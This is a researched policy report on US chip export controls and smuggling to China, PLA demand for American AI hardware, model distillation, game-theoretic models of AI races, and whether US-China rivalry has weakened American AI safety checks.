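President Trump later loosened the rules. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for such sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

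The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the change into law in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of export license applications for the H200 and weaker chips. Exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

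Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of licensed chips were still negligible in July because of scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be some 80,000 chips at about $30,000 each. In November, the company said it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them, but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

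Renting was the largest remaining gap. In 2009 BIS had advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could therefore rent them in, say, Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its details. In early December 2026, the main rules were:

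- Chips more powerful than the H200 need a licence for China, and officials presume that they will refuse it.
- Officials review applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case, though Nvidia is shipping none.
- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.
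- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

The November rule also removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exports of model weights, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

The rule's threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A company training a frontier model needs far more than that. This rule alone would not stop a military laboratory from renting a few dozen chips abroad, although other US rules on military customers might.

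### Smuggling

Chips also reach China illegally. In December 2025, the same month Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The total is probably much larger. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That is almost nine times the power of the computing equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of research, and nobody outside the industry can easily check the figure.

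The most prominent disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips and is under investigation over smuggling to China. Huang resigned in November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. He told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he had not suspected Megaspeed and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia now plans to make smaller cloud companies use a tool that verifies who is using its chips and where, according to Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

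### Which American chips has the PLA asked for?

Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Its own purchasing notices show that many units want them anyway. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis from CSET's continuing study of PLA requests, report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They describe three:

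- In July 2024 a unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.
- In May 2025 a research laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model how objects appear on radar and infrared sensors. It planned to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.
- In July 2025 another buyer wanted a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip designed for China, to run simulations.

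The second request shows that such work can take little hardware, since sixteen H100s are more than enough to run both models. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the version that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, so the laboratory would have benefited from American research whatever chips it used.

A larger count comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a specific AI chip. Nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reports that the requests included some from units that work on war games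 and simulated nuclear explosions, and one from a cybersecurity unit that wanted A100 servers to crack passwords. A request does not show that a supplier delivered the chips, so these records alone do not prove the claim in WireScreen's title that the PLA "has been acquiring" them. The records also begin three years before the controls, so 540 is not a count of attempts to evade them.

Universities and laboratories with military ties are another route. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* (June 2026) found that at least seven such institutions had sought Nvidia chips. It describes attempts to buy H200s through brokers or rent their computing power, often in small quantities. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought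 at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some buyers hid the chips inside large orders for many products. The 56 chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, which is close to the normal price of an H100. This suggests that small buyers did not have to pay much extra, though the average may mix cheap and expensive models.

Nvidia replies that the PLA's requests fall far short of the 100,000 chips that advanced AI uses. This is a good argument that the PLA is not training its own frontier models on American chips. It has little bearing on the uses in the notices, because most of them need only a few servers. Small orders are also harder for customs officers to catch than large ones.

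None of these studies can show how much the PLA depends on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot judge the scale from their data, and that many of the requests they read required Chinese technology.

### How large is the compute gap?

China's chip shortage is easiest to see in its data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI article from November, puts this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, so the main constraint is chips. Nvidia's licensed sales to China from August to October 2026 could have filled a second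 data centre of Horinger's size.

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, can't make up the difference soon. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia's chips provide about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. This does not mean that China has a hundredth of America's computing power, because Nvidia supplies most of the world and Chinese companies also use chips that they bought legally, rented or smuggled.

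Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Running finished models on Chinese chips is easier than training new ones, and it is where Huawei has advanced most. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Some companies also train models on Chinese chips. Zhipu reportedly uses Huawei's, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim. The PLA mostly needs to run models, so it can switch to Chinese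 chips sooner than companies that train models.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from American computing power without owning the chips. The developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and neither offers its services in China.

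In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy the abilities of American models.

In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model, to give several smaller models much of R1's skill at reasoning. By that standard, 13 million exchanges could be very useful. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are far too few to explain its success, though well-chosen examples could still have improved particular skills. Anthropic is the only source for the exchange counts and for the link to the three companies.

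DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by OpenAI's models. Other critics reply that American companies also trained on material they had no permission to use. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The critics' complaint about double standards is fair, but it does not answer the accusation.

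Distillation weakens any limit on access to American models, because those models' abilities can reach the PLA through a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers have also trained systems directly on American models' outputs. But a developer that uses distillation still needs chips to train and run its own model. It also needs a stronger model to copy from, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

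### Have the controls slowed the PLA?

Supporters of the controls, including McFaul and Bresnick, argue that the PLA gets its language models from commercial developers, so whatever slows the developers also slows the PLA. There is good evidence that the PLA uses commercial models. Its units have asked for DeepSeek models to help direct groups of uncrewed vehicles, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda. There is also good evidence that access to chips limits the developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

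It is less clear that delaying the developers also delays the PLA. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months, and some of that lag may have causes other than the limits, such as less money. A command system takes years to build, test and connect to other equipment, so a model that is six months older makes little difference to it, though the lag matters more in hacking.

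Supporters also say that scarce chips limit how widely the PLA can use AI. Critics answer that military uses need too little computing power for a shortage to limit them. A hacking unit running 1,000 agents day and night, each with a whole H100 to itself, would use just over 1 per cent of Horinger's capacity. The Chinese government could also give the PLA priority access to the country's chips and leave commercial users with the shortage. The supporters' argument would be stronger if the PLA wanted to run hundreds of thousands of agents, or to train large models on secret data that it could not share with companies.

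Another objection is that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Huang says they hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. Chinese companies that can't count on Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei and help fix its software. But Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and it has discouraged companies from using foreign chips even when Washington allowed the sales. Lifting the controls might therefore slow Huawei less than Huang suggests. His argument also applies only to finished chips. Selling China the machines and memory needed to make them would help Huawei directly.

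Critics add that the controls deepen distrust. When the US government labelled more Chinese firms "military companies" in June 2026, China's Commerce Ministry accused it of using security as a pretext to hold back Chinese business, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026). Chinese officials say much the same about many US measures, so it is hard to tell how much the chip rules add to the distrust.

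Better evidence about the PLA's hardware would help settle the argument. If the systems suppliers have delivered run well on Huawei chips, the controls matter little for those systems. The controls would be working if PLA units were cancelling projects for lack of chips or paying several times the normal price. The US government also knows little about who uses the chips that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government should require cloud companies to identify their customers.

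The new limits on renting chips will provide another test of whether the controls work. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. If rented chips were important to Chinese developers, their models should fall further behind in the year after the February 2027 deadline, unless smuggling or Huawei's output makes up for the loss. A wider gap would suggest that the controls slow the developers. To show that they also slow the PLA, researchers would need to find that its units were receiving new systems later or using them less.

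## Why might rivals take more risks with AI?

Rivals have a reason to cut precautions when a small lead could decide who wins and each fears the other's victory, and a reason to be careful when both think an accident would be worse than losing. Mathematical models make both arguments precise, but they can't show which one describes the United States and China.

### The security dilemma

When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel threatened and arm too, which can leave all of them less safe. Jervis (1978) gave the best-known account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

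Jervis used two games to explain when rivals can cooperate. In the stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, the outcome they all like best. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each hunter stays only if they trust the rest to stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. If they play only once, both cheat and do worse than if they had cooperated.

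Jervis thinks the main driver of the security dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A country that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin of safety over the Soviet Union to wait. The programme's supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

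Jervis also argued that the dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same language model can help a hospital or a military headquarters, and the PLA has asked for the same commercial models that Chinese businesses use. AI abilities are also hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the models inside can do, and developers may have stronger models than the ones they have released. Each government therefore has some reason to assume the worst about the other.

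### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this fear. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

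A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*.
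2. Winning this way is worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than *d*/*e*.

So the leader's safety level can be at most *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Above that, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety to win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for losing. If enmity rises to 1, the limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

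The follower never wins in this model, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader cut precautions. The percentages show that a smaller lead and greater enmity both raise the risk, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure capability or enmity on these scales.

### Can knowing more about a rival make the race riskier?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can raise the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

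A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little reason to cut safety, because it can't tell whether doing so would change who wins. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. If both teams know both capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk when enmity is high, but can reduce it when enmity is lower. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.4, the risk is 73 per cent if both teams know both capabilities and 82 per cent if each knows only its own.

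The result also depends on the assumption that the country with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made winning partly a matter of luck. In one of their examples, knowing a rival's capability was riskier only if a small lead of 0.1 points gave a country more than roughly a 65 per cent chance of winning. When luck mattered more, this knowledge was safer, because countries that saw they were far apart in capability competed less.

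They illustrate this with cases such as the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had only four missiles, compared with their own 40. Yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance can't explain most of the build-up.

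Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research. The firms can watch and respond to each other, so the threat of a renewed race can keep both from cheating. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating.

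The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish each other later. The United States and China have been competing for years and can respond to each other's moves, so the second model is probably closer to their situation. Fudenberg and Koh built it for companies but think it might also apply to the two countries.

### Is a close race the most dangerous kind?

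In Armstrong's two-team race, a bigger lead never increases the danger. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found exceptions in a model where countries can wait and learn. In each round, a country can deploy its most powerful version of a technology, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A country that is far behind, or does not much mind losing, tends to wait. A capable country slightly behind a bitter enemy is more likely to gamble. If it catches up, it can compete with a version it knows how to use more safely, so closing the gap can reduce the danger.

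In their model, safer technology can also lead to more disasters. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both countries deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the country that is behind can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. Lowering the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both countries would then deploy those versions.

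One experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played an idealised AI race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it.

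This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers had planned to test whether people were more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, and found no difference. Only then did they look at the effect of falling behind. In addition, the danger in the experiment fell on the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models harms both sides.

### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

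Most of these models assume that safety work slows development. Testing takes time and computing power, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developers who ignore safety may be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. But some safety work also makes a product better. Targeting software, for example, is more useful to a commander if it doesn't mistake buses for missile launchers. The trade-off between safety and speed is probably greatest for rare failures, because a developer can ignore them for years without losing customers.

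The winner of an AI race might take everything if superintelligence improved so fast that nobody could catch up. But a rival can have drones, translation tools or hacking tools of its own a few months later. Chinese models trail American ones by only about three to eight months, and distillation helps others catch up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that two countries can agree to pause more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller.

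Armstrong's model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and no worse than the worst possible defeat, which would not be true of many military accidents. In a later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that skips precautions, which gives it more reason to be careful. A developer has less reason to be careful about targeting errors that kill foreign civilians, since it bears little of the harm.

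A disaster could also be much worse than losing. If it counted as −1 instead of 0 in the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower would have more to lose and be less willing to gamble. The leader could then choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

Finally, most models of international races treat each country as one player, but several American and Chinese companies compete both with each other and with companies in the other country. More players usually means more risk. In the version of Armstrong's model in which teams have no information, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is zero for two teams, 33 per cent for three and 60 per cent for five.

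Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled this competition between companies. In the model, each of three laboratories wants to arrive first and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If one laboratory slowed down alone, the others would slow only part of the way.

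Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so the model does not predict either. But if the model is right about how companies respond, a government that wanted caution would have to restrain its own companies as well as negotiate with its rival.

### When would rivals hold back?

Fudenberg and Koh calculated how dangerous AI would have to be for two self-interested firms to slow down. This depends on three numbers: how much a firm's own progress raises its profits (*α*), how much its rival's progress lowers them (*β*), and how fast safety research advances compared with AI at full speed (*g*). If the rate of disaster during a race is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer stable. Between those rates, the firms could end up either racing constantly or sustaining a slowdown, depending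 on what each expects the other to do.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half the speed of AI, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because a firm that matches its pace gives up less growth. Somewhat surprisingly, the firms are therefore most certain to race when the danger is low.

Roussel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about countries. In their model, each country either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. There are four possible outcomes:

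- Both countries pause because they think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would like to pause, but each will do so only if it trusts the other to pause too. This is Jervis's stag hunt.
- The country in front pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

The outcome depends on what leaders believe about the danger, not on how large it really is. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls and scientists' open letters, but these don't show what leaders in Washington or Beijing think. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. In a separate RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also concluded that shared risks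 that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of racing believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. They add that a country well ahead could slow down near the end and use its lead to make the technology safe. Armstrong's model partly supports this second claim. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 lets the leader take every precaution.

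Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that seeking such a lead would provoke the race it is meant to win. They start from the supporters' own belief, which they illustrate with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage". If that is true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it or steal its results. The United States could avoid this in only three ways:

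- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to race against.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the data centres and electricity it would need.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead to spend on safety.

The argument is weaker if leads vary in size. An American lead of several months could give developers some time for testing while still leaving China hope of catching up. Countries also don't always attack a rival's dangerous project. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

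Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. But if racing alone were worth 11 points, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would do better to race whatever the other did.

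So the dispute is largely about how much a country would gain by winning the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman see little value in winning because the winner might face a war, lose control of the AI or see a few people at home use it to seize power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes countries care more about being ahead of their rivals than about safety. Even Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might race if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20 per cent chance that China would otherwise build one.

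The effort to get ahead may also increase hostility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to do the same. In Armstrong's model, if a country increased its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but this raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the level of safety it could maintain would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. The larger lead would improve safety only if enmity rose by less than 50%. Nobody has measured how much hostility a given lead creates, so the model can't show whether seeking one is worthwhile.

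A lead also helps only if the leader slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader pauses if safety research is close behind, but races on if safety research has fallen too far behind, which is when a pause would be most needed. American companies also compete with each other, so a laboratory that stopped for six months to run tests might stay ahead of its Chinese competitors but lose its customers to another American laboratory.

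## Has competition between the US and China made AI deployment riskier?

Fear of losing to China has helped weaken or delay some US government checks on AI, most clearly a testing order that President Trump postponed in May 2026. There is much less evidence that this fear has made companies release models too early, because American companies also compete with each other. China's government mainly wants AI used widely across the economy, and there is no public evidence that it has dropped a safety rule to keep up with the United States.

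### What would count as evidence?

Officials and executives often talk about an AI race, but talk alone does not make AI more dangerous. Better evidence of added risk would be a decision to drop a precaution, bring forward a release or block a rule because of the rival country. It is hard to establish that the rival was the reason, since anyone who already dislikes a rule can gain support by mentioning China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calling this an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

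On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed that Trump was right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The repeal did remove a precaution, but R1 can't have been the reason, because DeepSeek released it the day Trump revoked the order, and the Republican Party had already promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign.

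### The testing order of May 2026

The strongest American evidence is Trump's decision on 21 May 2026 to call off the signing of an order on AI testing, a few hours before the ceremony. The White House had drafted the order after Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, alarmed banks and officials in April. Under the order, companies could voluntarily let security agencies test their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

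Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised version. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. It covers only models that the National Security Agency's director designates based on classified hacking tests, and it rules out mandatory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the shorter period as one of two notable changes from the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

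Trump named China as his reason for delaying an executive order on voluntary AI testing, and the later version was weaker. But China may not have been the main reason. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described late lobbying by David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced AI and would have had to wait for the tests. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. People who spoke to Nextgov/FCW for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

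Even if lobbyists changed Trump's mind, the argument about China may have helped them. Sacks used it again after the signing, saying that the US could lose the race if an agency approved AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, because "we're only six to nine months ahead of China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If testing a finished model stopped work on the next one, then by that estimate a 90-day wait would use up between a third and a half of the American lead, and a 30-day wait between a ninth and a sixth. But a developer can go on training while officials test, so the wait mostly delays sales and public use.

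Sacks made a similar argument in July, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted his post as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Kimi K3 showed that Chinese developers were close behind, but it wasn't evidence that American testing had helped them. The testing order was only six weeks old, and a large model takes months to build.

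### China in the fight over state laws

AI companies and their investors have used China as an argument against regulation for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American development of technologies such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release.

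California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 because, he said, it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed a weaker law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Opponents may have influenced him with the argument about China, but he did not give it as his reason.

In 2025, industry groups used the same argument to support a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. A Lawfare article quotes advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Even so, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

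Trump then tried to limit state laws by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed that December, describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and states that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

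The order is good evidence that the administration used the race with China as a reason to oppose regulation. It is weaker evidence that the race made AI deployment riskier, because the order can't cancel a state law by itself. The order also gives other reasons, such as the cost of following 50 sets of rules. The only law it criticises by name is a Colorado law on discrimination, and its proposal for a national law would leave state child-safety rules in place.

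### Did companies or the military take more risks?

Competition has led OpenAI and Anthropic to loosen their safety policies, though neither singled out China. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. The clause lets OpenAI relax some requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That developer could be Chinese, like DeepSeek, or American, like xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors rushed ahead.

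Other evidence suggests that American companies are rushing because they compete with each other. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it spent safety-testing new models from months to days, under pressure from competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explained why a company would hurry even if China had no AI industry. A developer earns back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay costs it money.

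AI companies can gain from describing AI development as a race with China when they lobby the government. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded that Altman's claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 proposals for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, partly to argue for looser copyright rules.

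The military evidence is more direct. The *AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by describing AI as a race for "global dominance" and aims to speed up military adoption, according to Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, went further. In a memo on AI strategy, he described military AI as a race and told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. He also wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

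Few officials have stated the trade-off so openly, but the memo does not show that any unit skipped a particular test or used a system that then failed, and the formal requirement for human judgement over the use of force stayed in place. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, partly because of warnings about China. This increase is even weaker evidence that competition made deployment riskier, because some of the money could pay for better testing.

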